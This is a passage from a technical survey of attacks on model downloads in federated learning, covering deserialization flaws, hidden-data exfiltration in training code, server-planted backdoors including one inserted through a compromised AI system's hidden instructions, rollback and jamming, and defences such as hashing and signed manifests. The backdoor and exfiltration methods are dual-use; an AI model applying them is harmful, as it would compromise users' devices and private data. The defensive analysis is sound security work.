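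With a public log, clients would not need to communicate with each other. The server would publish one model hash per round, and each client would refuse to train on a model with a different hash. This works only if everyone sees the same log entry. A log can also cover the finished model, which masks cannot do because devices that receive the model at release do not upload anything for secure aggregation.

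| Check | What it relies on | Added cost | If models differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash in the mask | Secrets between honest clients | One hash per client | The sum is unreadable |
| Signed hashes between clients | Public keys known in advance | Usually one more round of messages | Clients abort |
| Intermediate servers | One honest intermediate server and two honest clients | Extra servers and messages | The scheme detects it |
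| Committee vote | Enough honest committee members | A hash from each client to the committee | The minority is left out |
| Public log | Everyone seeing the same log | One lookup per client | Clients refuse to train |

For training rounds with pairwise masks, the hash in the mask seems the best default because it adds so little overhead. Adding a log or a signed exchange would help, because either would also alert clients to the attack.

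### What the server can do with identical models

These checks prove that clients received the same model, but not that the model is harmless. The server can send everyone the same bins or trap weights, and in a small federation that may be enough to recover most of the data. It can also put the same canary in every copy. Secure aggregation then hides which client triggered it, but this gives little protection if the canary reacts to something unique, such as a person's name. In principle, a server could design a model that stays inactive for every record without that name, which would isolate the target even though every client receives the same model.

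Comparing models within a round also doesn't stop attacks that combine several rounds. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Lam and colleagues in which the server sends the same model in every round and uses records of who took part to separate the individual updates. If clients train on the same data each time and only one is missing from the second round, the difference between the two rounds' summed updates is that client's update. This could work against hospitals but is unlikely to work against phones that take part only once.

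The final model can be harmful even when every client receives the same copy. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies a server that plants a backdoor in the final version of a question-answering model. Comparing hashes doesn't expose the backdoor because all the copies match. The paper instead tests whether clients could notice that the last change to the model is unusually large compared with those in earlier rounds. It also notes that the attacker could respond by limiting the size of the change.

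### When models differ for good reasons

In *asynchronous* training, clients do not wait for each other, and the server combines updates that started from different versions of the model. A check that rejects any difference between clients' models would make asynchronous training impossible. Pasquini and colleagues describe efficient protection for such systems as an open problem.

The server could aggregate only updates that started from the same version, but smaller groups hide each client less well, and waiting for larger groups would lose much of the speed. Accepting any version from a public list of genuine ones would also be unsafe, because the server could send the target an early version and everyone else a recent one, so that the target's larger gradient dominates the sum. Limiting the age of accepted versions would make this attack harder, especially late in training, when recent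 versions differ little.

Personalised training is easier to protect if each client keeps its personal layers on its own device. The server then sends only the shared layers, whose hashes clients can compare. Protection is harder if the server sends a different model to each group of similar clients. Clients could compare hashes within their group, but a malicious server could put the target in a group with clients it controls. The server would know those clients' updates and could subtract them from the sum, so each group would also need a minimum size and some assurance that most of its members are honest.

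## Model files and training code that compromise the device

The altered models described in the last two sections do damage even if the client's software works as intended. A download can also take over that software. Loading the model file may run code that an attacker put inside it, or the server may send malicious training code for the client to run.

### Model files that run code

Many Python programs save models with *pickle*, a format that stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. The instructions can call functions, so whoever writes the file can make the program that loads it run code of their choice. The file can still produce a working model, so the user has no reason to be suspicious.

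PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, relies on pickle for its model files. Its loading function has a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, that refuses arbitrary objects. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a toolkit for testing models against attacks that did not use this mode, so a malicious model could run code on the machine that was testing it. (A CVE number identifies a publicly reported vulnerability.)

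Other model loaders have had similar flaws. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes one in an NVIDIA library that could give an attacker full administrative control. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12484*, one type of layer in the Keras library could load pickle data from its configuration. A file that appears only to describe a network can therefore contain pickle data.

These attacks often require the victim to do something. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that an attacker can exploit only if the target opens a malicious file or visits a malicious page. This requirement offers little protection in federated learning, because the client automatically opens the server's file in every round.

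### Flaws in federated learning frameworks

This kind of flaw is hard to remove. In 2022, for example, NVIDIA fixed two in NVIDIA FLARE, its toolkit for building federations. Both came from using pickle on data from the network. Tenable's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) describes the first, which affected the transport of security credentials. The second could let an attacker with no account run code remotely, and OSV's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10.

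According to Kodem's *CVE-2022-34668*, NVIDIA fixed the second flaw by replacing pickle with MessagePack, a format for plain data. MessagePack cannot store every Python object, so NVIDIA added support for some of FLARE's own objects and told users to convert the rest to arrays or bytes.

FOBS, FLARE's module for this conversion, later had a flaw of its own. *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, warns that a malicious FOBS message might lead to code execution. The description doesn't explain how or specify whether the message has to come from the server or a client. The weak point is probably the step that turns plain data back into objects.

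Version 2.7.2 fixed this flaw and two others. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* describes one of them, which let someone without an account bypass authorisation in FLARE's dashboard. An outsider might use such a flaw to gain the powers of the server's operator.

Other frameworks have had the same problem. The vulnerability database Intruder lists vantage6, which used pickle by default until version 4.0.0. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting fedml package* (2026) lists no fixed version for FedML.

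| Framework | Flaw | Affected versions | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA FLARE | Pickle in the transport of credentials | Before 2.1.2 | 9.8 | Update to 2.1.2 |
| NVIDIA FLARE | Pickle in data from the network | Before 2.1.4 | 9.8 | 2.1.4, which uses MessagePack |
| NVIDIA FLARE | Unsafe loading of FOBS messages | Before 2.7.2 | 8.8 | Update to 2.7.2 |
| vantage6 | Pickle as the default format | Before 4.0.0 | 7.2 | Update to 4.0.0 or choose JSON |
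| FedML | Unsafe loading of untrusted data | All | Medium | None listed in April 2026 |

GCVE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) includes an assessment in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of the FOBS flaw. The assessment dates from the day after the flaw became public, so it provides little evidence about later attacks.

### Memory errors in data-only formats

A format that contains only data gives an attacker no direct way to run code, but the program that reads it can still have bugs. Model files typically begin with a header that lists the number and shapes of the arrays that follow. The program calculates from these values how much memory to reserve and how much data to copy.

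Suppose a model file's header declares an array of 65,536 by 65,536 numbers. The array has 2³² entries, one more than the largest value a 32-bit counter can hold, so the counter wraps around to zero. A program that doesn't check for this reserves no memory and writes the array over whatever lies nearby. This may only crash the program, but an attacker who controls what gets overwritten can sometimes run code.

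The best-documented case is llama.cpp, a C and C++ program that runs language models on personal computers and phones. Its GGUF file format stores a model's weights and metadata. Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* describes several potentially exploitable memory errors that a researcher reported in January 2024 and the developers patched within a week.

OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* describes a later flaw, in which a length check failed when a GGUF file declared a very long vocabulary entry. Build b5662 fixed this flaw, which had a severity of 8.8. The catalogue *llama.cpp — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* includes a memory overflow from March 2026 that bypassed an earlier fix. In May, oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026), a post to a security mailing list, reported more GGUF flaws, including reads outside the intended memory and files that could exhaust memory.

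Tokarev and Itach (2026) presented ten llama.cpp vulnerabilities in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August. They had examined how llama.cpp reads GGUF metadata, its Android interface and its web server. The two vulnerabilities they explain in detail occur because one part of the program frees memory that another part is still using, not because of a file error.

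Tokarev and Itach's Android case still shows what an attacker can do after taking over an app. Their code ran inside the app, where Android blocked ordinary system commands. But it had all the app's privileges, so an attacker could read the app's private files, steal stored credentials or misuse its network access. If the app takes part in federated learning, the private files may include the training data.

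Fixes have been slow. Tokarev and Itach reported the first flaw in July 2025, and the project closed several reports without a fix. When they checked again on 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched, so they published their own patches. llama.cpp had removed the vulnerable Android sample code in build b7446, but many developers had already copied it into their apps and have to replace it themselves.

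Because llama.cpp is mainly used to run finished models, these flaws matter more when a model is released than during training. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio build on llama.cpp, so the same malicious file can attack many products.

### A second model hidden in the first

If the client runs the server's training code without restrictions, the code can upload the private data to the attacker. If only the client update is allowed to leave the device, the attacker needs a more elaborate attack that hides the data in the update.

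The attack in *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains two models that share the same parameters. The server must be able to supply the training code and read the resulting update. It does not need to alter the architecture, choose which clients take part or send different clients different models.

The malicious code lists all the model's parameters in order and takes every second one. These form a secret model M′, whose input is an image's number and whose output is the image itself. For image x_i with number code I_i, the code minimises

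L₁(M′(I_i), x_i) + L₂(M′(I_i), x_i)

where L₁ and L₂ are two measures of the difference between the images. The code first trains the ordinary model on its official task, then trains the secret model to memorise the images. After the upload, the server picks out the same parameters, rebuilds M′ and enters the numbers one by one to get the images back.

Each number becomes a sum of Fibonacci numbers, so 49 becomes 34 + 13 + 2. The input has a 1 in the positions for those three numbers and 0 elsewhere. This gives neighbouring images clearly different codes. An earlier scheme included each image's class label in the code, which made images of the same class hard to tell apart. On CIFAR-100, leaving out the labels raised recovery from 1.4% to 98.6%.

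The experiments used 20 clients and ResNet-18. Under FedAvg, with ten passes over the local data, they gave these averages over five trials:

| Dataset | Images targeted | Images recovered | PSNR in decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 128 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 512 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 506 | 22 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 64 | 61 | 25 |
| CelebA faces | 64 | 64 | 31 |

The recovered images are nearly perfect copies when there are 128 small images, but visibly degraded when there are 512. The secret model has limited capacity. Half of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million parameters is about 5.6 million, while 64 ImageNet pictures contain 9.6 million colour values. To fit large pictures in, the attack splits them into blocks and gives each block its own code.

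The paper claims that the attack is hard to detect, but the evidence is mixed. The training loss rose slightly in the first round and then fell as usual, but the paper does not report the model's accuracy on its official task, so the attack's effect on that accuracy is unclear. The attack also lengthens training. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 images on the device, ordinary training took 32.8 seconds and memorising 512 of them took another 19.2 seconds, a 59% increase that a client could notice if it knew how long training should take.

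Gong, Wang and colleagues also suggest that the attack could defeat secure aggregation if malicious code interfered with how clients compress their updates. They do not test this idea.

### A loss term that writes images into the weights

Li, Zhang and Luo (2026), in *FedCVESA*, use a simpler method that stores one pixel value in each chosen parameter. The server adds a term to the loss on its target clients:

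L = L_task − γ · corr(θ, d)

Here L_task is the ordinary loss, θ is the list of chosen parameters, d is the list of pixel values, and γ sets the strength of the attack. The correlation is close to 1 when the parameters rise and fall in step with the pixels, so minimising L pushes the parameters towards that pattern.

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the parameters can stay small. If three pixels have the values 0, 128 and 255, the parameters −0.02, 0 and 0.02 correlate with them almost perfectly. To recover the image, the server rescales the parameters to the range 0 to 255, which gives 0, 127.5 and 255.

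Ordinary averaging would mix these values with those from other clients and erase the image, so the server copies each chosen parameter directly from the target client's update and averages only the rest. The server needs much more control than in the previous attack, because it has to choose the targets, change their loss function, see their individual updates and alter the aggregation. As tested, the attack would not work with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates.

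In the experiments, all ten clients took part in each of 100 rounds. The average pixel error was as low as 5.2% with one CIFAR-10 image from each of five clients. Accuracy stayed between 80.77% and 81.21% as the attack's strength varied, close to the accuracy without an attack. In the same test, the lowest errors for two sets of simpler greyscale images were 25% and 20%, although this measure exaggerates errors in nearly black pixels.

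The attack can also store more data. With 50 images from each of the ten clients, the error on CIFAR-10 was 16% and accuracy was 80.85%. These figures depend on spreading the chosen parameters across the whole network. When Li, Zhang and Luo put them all at its beginning, accuracy fell to 75.71%.

A server that sees individual updates could read the images directly from the upload, without preserving them in the global model. Preserving them adds a risk, because the finished model then contains the images, and anyone who receives it and knows which parameters to read can recover them.

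Both papers report laboratory demonstrations on public image collections, and neither describes a real attack on a deployed federation. *FedCVESA* calls its experiments a proof of concept.

### Restricting what a download can do

A client that already knows the architecture can replace a flexible file format with a fixed number of parameters in a fixed order, and reject any file of the wrong length. For Gboard's next-word model, which has 1.4 million parameters, the file would be 5.6 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Such a simple parser has few places for errors, and a memory-safe programming language would prevent most of the remaining errors. This protects the device from malicious files but not from harmful values in a valid file, such as the altered weights that leak data.

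The app can also include the training code, so that the server sends only parameters and a few settings within fixed limits. The server then cannot add a secret model or a loss term, but each new kind of training requires an app update. Operators who want to keep sending code can require independent review and a signature that ties the file to the approved version.

Code review also has to cover the libraries that the code uses. Gong, Wang and colleagues describe attackers who publish a malicious package under the name of a company's internal library, with a higher version number, so that automated tools install it instead. They also suggest comparing hashes of the model before and after training, but honest training also changes the parameters, so the hashes would differ even without an attack. A hash of the training code would be more useful.

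Even if all clients have the same code hash, someone still has to read the code, because it can check which device it is running on and attack only one user.

*Sandboxing* runs the downloaded code in a restricted environment, and *least privilege* means giving the code only the access it needs. A training process could run separately from the rest of the app, with no network access and no files except the examples for its task. Malicious code in that process then couldn't read passwords or messages elsewhere on the phone unless the attacker also found a flaw in the sandbox.

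The training examples remain exposed, because the code has to read them and return an update. Limiting the size of the update does not help much. Even an update to Gboard's small model could hold 5.6 megabytes, enough for hundreds of thousands of words if malicious code filled it with text.

Noise can make this channel less useful, but trusted code outside the sandbox has to add it because the malicious program could leave it out. When Gong, Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise of 0.001 to the gradients, it hardly affected recovery. At 0.004, the attack still recovered 431 of 512 CIFAR-10 images, but only about 11 of 32 Mini-ImageNet images. The researchers did not calibrate the noise to a differential privacy guarantee, so their tests do not show how well such a guarantee would protect the records.

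## Tampered, outdated and blocked models

A model file can have the right format, contain no malicious code and leak no private data, yet still harm the devices that use it. An attacker may change the parameters to make the model less accurate, insert a backdoor, replay an old version in place of the current one, or block the model from arriving. In federated learning, researchers have demonstrated server-side backdoors and jamming only in simulation. They seem to have published no experiments on replayed models or backdoors inserted in transit, so the argument that those attacks would work is based on related results.

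### Setting the parameters directly

A malicious client can influence the global model only through its update, which the server averages with everyone else's. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) showed that a participant can still replace the whole model with a backdoored one, but this takes a very large update. In the experiments of Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, ten clients take part in each round and the server applies a quarter of their average update. One client's update therefore counts for 1/40. If the other updates are close to zero and the attacker wants the model θ*, it has to send

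40 · (θ* − θ(t))

An update that large is easy to notice. Clipping shrinks it to a fixed maximum length, and other aggregation rules discard updates that differ too much from the rest.

A malicious server can send θ* directly, without enlarging an update or waiting to be selected. It can also switch off the aggregation rule's defences, because it runs them. Research on these defences usually assumes an honest server. For example, *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks by clients, assumes a trustworthy server that can read every update.

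Making the model less accurate is even simpler, since random parameters would be enough. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a server that returns wrong results to make the model unusable. A client that tests the model on its own data would notice a sudden collapse in accuracy, but could mistake small changes for ordinary variation between rounds. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attacker can also slow training so much that it amounts to a denial of service.

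Encryption normally stops someone on the network from tampering with a download, but only if the client is connected to the right server. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes how a compromised certificate authority issued a fraudulent certificate for Google, which let Iran spy on traffic to Google within the country. An attacker in that position could both read and replace a model being sent to a client.

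An intruder who reaches only some clients controls their copies completely but has much less control over the global model. Suppose the intruder adds Δ to the parameters sent to a client with a share w of the data. If the client returns its trained parameters, they still include Δ, which moves the average by about wΔ. The server's clipping and other checks then apply as they would to a malicious client's update. If the client returns only the difference from the model it received, Δ cancels out and influences the update only through its effect on local training.

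*SecureDrive-FL* (2026) describes a driver-monitoring system and considers an intruder who alters uploads. The server keeps the previous global model if a monitored value is more than three standard deviations from its mean. This protects the global model from a bad round, but a device that received altered parameters would still use them.

### Backdoors sent to one client or to all

*Sniper Backdoor* (Abad, Paguada and colleagues, 2022) studies a server that sends a backdoored model to one client and clean models to the rest. Its example is a group of banks that train a credit-scoring model together, where the attacker wants to harm only one bank.

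In this scenario, clients upload anonymously, so the server first has to identify which models come from its target. It uses the uploaded models to train GANs that generate 5,000 images resembling each client's data. It then simulates the whole federation with these images and trains another network to recognise models from the same client. That network's accuracy ranged from 78% to 97%. If the server can already identify each client, such as a bank or hospital, it can skip this step, though it still needs suitable training data.

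Near the end of training, the server retrains the global model on a mix of ordinary images and images altered to contain a trigger. In the simpler version, the trigger is four white pixels in the bottom right corner. In one test, the model labels a T-shirt with these pixels "ankle boot" but still labels other T-shirts correctly. The trigger worked in up to 99% of cases for handwritten digits, 96% for letters and 94% for clothing, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly fell. A more elaborate trigger that differs for each image reached 84% on CIFAR-100. These are the best results from several settings, and the federations had only 5 to 13 clients.

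Many existing defences fail here because they need an honest server. In one alternative, clients test the global model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it, but the victim would be outnumbered. The victim might not vote against the model anyway, since its accuracy on clean data hardly changes. Abad, Paguada and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, which searches for a class that a model can be made to predict with unusually small changes to an image. It never identified the right class, probably because the backdoor affected images from only one original class. Clients that compare hashes of the models they receive would catch this attack, because the victim's copy differs from the others.

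Hashes would not reveal a backdoor that every client receives. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) put such a backdoor in the initial model in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*. Their server is honest, but it pre-trains the model on 10,000 synthetic examples from a compromised AI system. Hidden instructions make the system add a trigger and a false label to a fifth of the examples. The trigger is the meaningless token "cf" in film reviews and the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" in news articles. A malicious server could plant the same backdoor.

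All clients then train honestly for 50 rounds. The table compares the results with those of a clean federation and of one in which a single client poisons its data. The large federation has 100 clients, 15 of which take part in each round, and the small one has ten, which all take part in every round. The ranges cover evenly and unevenly distributed data.

| Data and federation | Ordinary accuracy, clean model | Ordinary accuracy, backdoored initial model | Trigger success, backdoored initial model | Trigger success, one poisoning client |
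|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, large | 87–90% | 87–89% | 99.5–99.8% | 64–66% |
| Film reviews, small | 88–91% | 88–90% | 99.8% | 100% |
| News topics, large | 90–92% | 90–92% | 94–96% | 7–8% |
| News topics, small | 84–93% | 83–93% | 96–99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 images, large | 56–69% | 52–65% | 74–79% | 6–11% |

Starting with a backdoored model gives the attacker a big advantage in the large federation but none in the small one. The comparison understates what a malicious client can do, because the one tested did not enlarge its updates. The film-review figures somewhat exaggerate the backdoor's effect, since adding the trigger made even clean models misclassify 11% to 42% of the reviews.

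### Whether honest training removes a backdoor

In the large federation, the success of the triggers fell only slightly over the 50 rounds. Honest clients have no examples with the trigger, so their training does not directly correct the model's response to it, though the response can still fade as the parameters change for other reasons. Fifty rounds is few compared with the 3,000 that Gboard's next-word model needed, and the clients trained at a low learning rate, which probably helped the backdoor survive.

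Backdoors that clients insert often fade faster. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Traditional Threats* that later honest updates greatly reduce these backdoors' success and eventually make them fail. They designed a more persistent attack that trains the model on many combinations of the trigger's parts. On a set of traffic signs, its success rate 120 rounds after the attack was over 50% higher than an earlier method's. *BackFed* now includes durability in its standard test by continuing to train for 300 rounds after the attack stops.

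A server that remains malicious can choose a durable design or reinsert the backdoor every round. A backdoor sent to a single client is easier to lose, because the client's next download overwrites it. Abad, Paguada and colleagues wait until training is nearly over, which makes the victim more likely to keep the altered copy.

If an attacker changes the model at final release, no later round corrects it, and devices use that copy until they receive a replacement. The operator's quality checks may not detect the change, because ordinary accuracy can stay the same, and an attacker who replaces the file after the checks avoids them. A staged rollout may not detect it either, because a backdoor with a rare trigger may cause no visible problems until the attacker uses it.

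### Returning a device to an old model

In a *rollback attack*, the attacker sends a device an earlier genuine model instead of the current one. The old model's signature is still valid, so a device that checks only the signature accepts it unless the signed information also includes something like a version number or expiry date. A *freeze attack* keeps a device on the version it already has by hiding newer ones. An attacker who can block traffic may be able to do this without breaking the encryption.

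After release, an attacker can send clients an old model, without changing any of its parameters, to restore weaknesses the operator has since fixed. If the operator retrained an image filter because people had learned to fool it, the adversarial images that fooled the old version would work again. A backdoor that the operator had found and removed would also return.

An old model may also contain information that the operator tried to remove, for example by retraining without one person's records or by adding differential privacy. An attacker who can already read the old file gains less from rolling a device back to it, because they can examine the file directly. Rollback matters more if the attacker has only an encrypted copy that the victim's device can open. It also exposes the removed information again to other people who can query that device.

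During training, old models interfere with averaging. Suppose a parameter was 1.00 in round 50 and has fallen to 0.40 by round 100. If two of ten equally weighted clients receive the round-50 model and all ten return their trained parameters, the average before any local changes is

0.8 · 0.40 + 0.2 · 1.00 = 0.52

A fifth of the progress since round 50 is lost. The damage can be greater, because the average of two neural networks may perform worse than either of them. If all ten clients receive the old model, the server loses all 50 rounds of progress since then, apart from what one new round of training adds.

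Clients can avoid the pull towards 1.00 by returning only the difference from the model they received, but the server then adds a change computed at outdated parameters. Asynchronous training tolerates some outdated updates. But if a system binds secure aggregation masks to the model's hash, one outdated copy can make the whole sum unreadable, so replaying an old model to a single client may waste the round for everyone.

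### Jamming the download

The clearest evidence that outdated models do harm comes from a study of radio interference. *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2022) simulates ten radio sensors that learn to distinguish two kinds of signal. Each sensor has 1,000 examples and trains a network of 14,626 parameters. Without an attack, the global model is 94.4% accurate after 100 rounds.

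If an attacker jams a sensor's *uplink*, its update doesn't reach the server, and the server averages the rest. If the attacker jams the *downlink*, the sensor never receives the global model and continues from its own previous one:

θ_k(t+1) = θ_k(t) + local change

The sensor still uploads the result, which the server includes in the average. After several rounds, the sensor's parameters may have moved far from those of the other devices. This would explain why jamming the downlink can do more damage than removing the sensor's updates.

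The attacker targets the uplink of sensors whose own models have low accuracy, since they probably hold unusual data that the others can't supply. It targets the downlink of sensors whose models have high accuracy, because cutting them off slows convergence the most. It has no test data, so it estimates accuracy by overhearing the uploads for three rounds and measuring how far each sensor's model is from the global one. A large distance suggests low accuracy.

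Encryption would prevent the attacker from measuring these distances. Shi and Sagduyu suggest that the attacker could instead watch how sensors act on their predictions, such as whether they leave a radio channel when its main user appears.

The table gives the accuracy of the global model after the attack. With only two kinds of signal, random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Sensors attacked per round | Uplink | Downlink | Both |
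|---|---|---|---|
| One, always the same | 91.4% | 63.1% | 64.1% |
| Two, always the same | 87.3% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| One on average, up to two at a time | 90.3% | 93.5% | 92.1% |
| Two on average, up to four at a time | 93.6% | 93.9% | 91.9% |

Downlink jamming does by far the most damage, but only if the attacker jams the same target without pause. A sensor that receives the model even occasionally can apparently catch up. Shi and Sagduyu call the combined attack the strongest in general, although it was no better than downlink jamming alone against one or two fixed targets.

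When the attacker jammed the downlink of one sensor at a time, the final accuracy also depended heavily on which sensor was targeted, ranging from 63.1% to 96.2%. At the top of that range, jamming slightly improved the model. The average over all ten targets was about 86%, compared with 91% for jamming the uplink. The 63.1% figure is therefore a worst case from one small simulated network.

The downlink jamming attack also depends on sensors uploading models trained from an old starting point. A phone in Google's system carries nothing over from earlier rounds, so it should drop out of the round if its download fails. A server with permanent clients could get similar protection by rejecting updates that did not start from the current model. Jamming the downlink would then only remove the client's data, as jamming the uplink does.

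Shi and Sagduyu also tested conditions less favourable to the attacker. If some sensors need two rounds to train, the attacker can save energy by jamming them only when they communicate. If jamming sometimes fails, the attacker must weigh a sensor's importance against the chance of success. In one such test, jamming both links of seven sensors reduced accuracy to 76.7%, compared with 87.1% when the attacker chose targets in simpler ways.

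Later work extends these attacks to networks without a central server, where neighbouring devices exchange models directly. *Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks* (2023) places jammers with limited range where they can disrupt the most important devices, and finds that performance drops significantly, again in simulation. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues explain that such attacks can split the network into isolated parts. They suggest imitating jamming in tests by dropping messages or forcing timeouts in each round.

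### Blocking chosen clients despite encryption

An attacker who controls a router or part of an internet provider's network can block traffic without jamming radio signals. Li, Guo and colleagues describe attacks that cut off the server entirely and others that reduce bandwidth or delay replies. These weaker attacks also slow convergence and make the model worse.

Severi and colleagues show how such an attacker can damage one part of the model's behaviour while leaving the rest almost intact. They assume the traffic is encrypted, so the attacker can see which clients communicate in each round but cannot read their updates. The attacker also joins the federation as a client, so it receives every global model.

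After each round, it measures how much the model has improved on a chosen class of data:

L(t) = loss of the previous model − loss of the new model

The attacker credits each round's improvement on the target class to every client in that round, then averages each client's credits over time. Clients that hold many examples of the class tend to appear in rounds when the model gets better at it. After 30 rounds, the attacker blocks the clients with the highest averages.

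In a test on encyclopaedia articles, 15 of 60 clients held examples of the chosen class. Blocking the five that the attacker ranked highest reduced accuracy on that class from 53% to 6%, while blocking five at random left it at 54%. The same attack reduced accuracy from 55% to 38% on clothing images, but only from 80% to 78% on handwritten digits, where the attacker had more trouble finding the clients that held the class. Across the encrypted tests, overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average, so an operator who monitors only overall accuracy might miss the attack.

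Severi and colleagues blocked clients' uploads to the server. Blocking a client's download would have the same effect if the client drops out when it can't fetch the model, because the server would again receive nothing from it. For example, the attack could make a word predictor worse for a minority language if most of its speakers live in a region whose network the attacker controls.

As a defence, the server can use the same ranking to select helpful clients more often. In one text test, the attack reduced accuracy on the chosen class from 87% to 17%, while the defence raised it to 96%. For the defence to work, the server needs examples of the class it wants to protect, and enough clients with relevant data must still be able to reach the server. When the attacker in the encyclopaedia test blocked the 15 clients it ranked highest, accuracy on the chosen class fell to zero.

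## Secure channels and signed models

TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind https addresses, protects the connection that carries a model to a device, while a digital signature protects the file itself, however it is delivered. Together they stop most outsiders from altering or replaying a model, but a client can't use either to check whether the model is safe to train.

### What an encrypted connection guarantees

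When a phone opens a TLS connection, the server sends a certificate, in which a *certificate authority* (CA) vouches that a public key belongs to a particular domain name. The phone checks the name, the expiry date and the CA's signature, which must lead back to a CA that the phone already trusts. The server then signs the messages exchanged so far, which proves that it holds the matching secret key. The two sides also agree on new encryption keys for the connection.

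Once the secure connection is set up, data travels in numbered, encrypted records, each with a tag that only the two ends can compute. An attacker on the network can't read the model. If they change, repeat or reorder a record, the tag no longer matches and the phone drops the connection. Replaying a recording of an earlier download also fails, because each connection uses different keys. However, the server can still send an old file over a new connection.

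Android and iOS both block unencrypted web traffic from apps by default, unless the developer declares an exception. The Hacker News reported in February 2026 that apps built for Android 17, then in its first beta, can no longer allow unencrypted traffic with a single setting and need a separate security configuration. These rules mainly cover the platforms' standard networking tools, so an app with its own networking library may have to enforce encryption itself.

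Hospitals and banks depend more on the defaults of their federated learning framework. NVIDIA FLARE and OpenFL normally set up TLS with certificates for both server and clients. Flower's server needs a certificate unless the operator explicitly starts it in an insecure mode, as its beginners' examples do. It authenticates individual clients only if the operator turns this on. These defaults protect the connection, but none of the three frameworks is known to add a separate signature to each round's global model by default.

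### Wrongly issued certificates

A device trusts many CAs, and usually any of them can issue a certificate for any name. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, recall that VeriSign, then a leading CA, issued a software-signing certificate in Microsoft's name to an attacker who claimed to work there. The same kind of failure affects connections, as the fraudulent Google certificate used in Iran showed.

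An attacker can sometimes get a certificate that works for a victim's domain without deceiving the CA about their own identity. In 2009 researchers found that many CAs would sign a certificate for a name made up of the victim's domain, a null byte and then a domain the attacker owned. Many programs stopped reading at the null byte and accepted the certificate as valid for the victim's domain. Samuel and colleagues also warn that a government can compel a CA to issue a certificate.

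*Certificate pinning* protects against all of these. The app contains the public key it expects, or a hash of it, and rejects any other key even if a trusted CA has certified it. An operator who loses the pinned key can lock out every installed copy of the app, so apps usually pin a backup key. Pinning does not protect against an intruder who controls the real server, because that server has the right key.

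In *mutual authentication*, the client has a certificate too and proves that it holds the matching secret key. This keeps outsiders from downloading the global model or joining a round under a hospital's name. It is practical for ten hospitals but much harder for millions of phones, because each phone would need its own certificate.

Mutual authentication doesn't protect a client from a fake server that has a wrongly issued certificate. Suppose an attacker with such a certificate sits between a hospital and the real server. The attacker can't pass the hospital's proof of identity on to the real server, because the proof covers the messages of one particular connection. But they can still accept whatever the hospital presents, send it a malicious model and read the update that comes back. To prevent this, the hospital has to pin the server's key or trust only a CA that the federation runs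 itself.

### Where the connection's protection ends

TLS protects data between the two ends of one connection. If the operator distributes models through a content delivery network, the phone's connection often ends at the network's nearest machine, which fetches the model from the operator over a second connection and holds it unencrypted. Someone who controls that machine can replace the model or keep serving an old copy, and the phone still receives a valid certificate.

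The server is a weak point too. Samuel and colleagues point out that a server's TLS key is always unencrypted in its memory, and often on its disk. An intruder may not need to steal the key, because they can use the compromised server to answer requests. TLS also stops protecting the model once a device has saved it, so malware that can write to the app's storage can change the file before the app loads it.

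*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* raises a more basic objection, that public-key cryptography can deliver a message to the right recipient without showing that the recipient is trustworthy. This matters as much for the upload as for the download, because a client may have a secure connection to a server that is trying to obtain its data.

### Signing a model, step by step

A signature can cover the route from the operator's signing machine to the moment the device loads the model. The model usually consists of several files, and signing each one separately would let an attacker combine a new file with an old one. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, therefore recommends one signed list, the *manifest*, for the whole collection. For a federated round, the operator would do the following:

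1. Compute a hash of every file that the client will use, including the training plan. Very large files can be split into pieces and hashed in parallel.
2. Write the hashes into a manifest, together with each file's name and size, the model's name and version, the round number and an expiry time.
3. Put the manifest into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
4. Sign those bytes and send the signature along with the manifest and the files.

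The client first checks that the signature comes from a key it accepts for this model, then that the manifest is fresh, and then that the files match their hashes. It should open the files only after these checks, because a malformed model file can exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. The client can also use the listed file sizes to stop a download that runs past the expected length.

CoSAI advises checking the model right after download and again just before loading, because an attacker could swap the file after the first check. An attacker could still swap it after the second check if the program hashes the file on disk and then reads it from disk again, so a careful client loads the same bytes it has just hashed.

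The hashes also have to cover everything that runs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes attacks in which attackers change templates and settings after the weights are signed. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would prevent these attacks, but the paper finds that open model hubs rarely do this. In federated learning, signing only the checkpoint would leave the plan open to the same kind of tampering.

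### One delivery and one replay

Suppose several hospitals train a model called chest-xray. At 10:00 the operator signs this manifest for round 42:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Model and version | chest-xray, 2.1 |
| Round | 42 |
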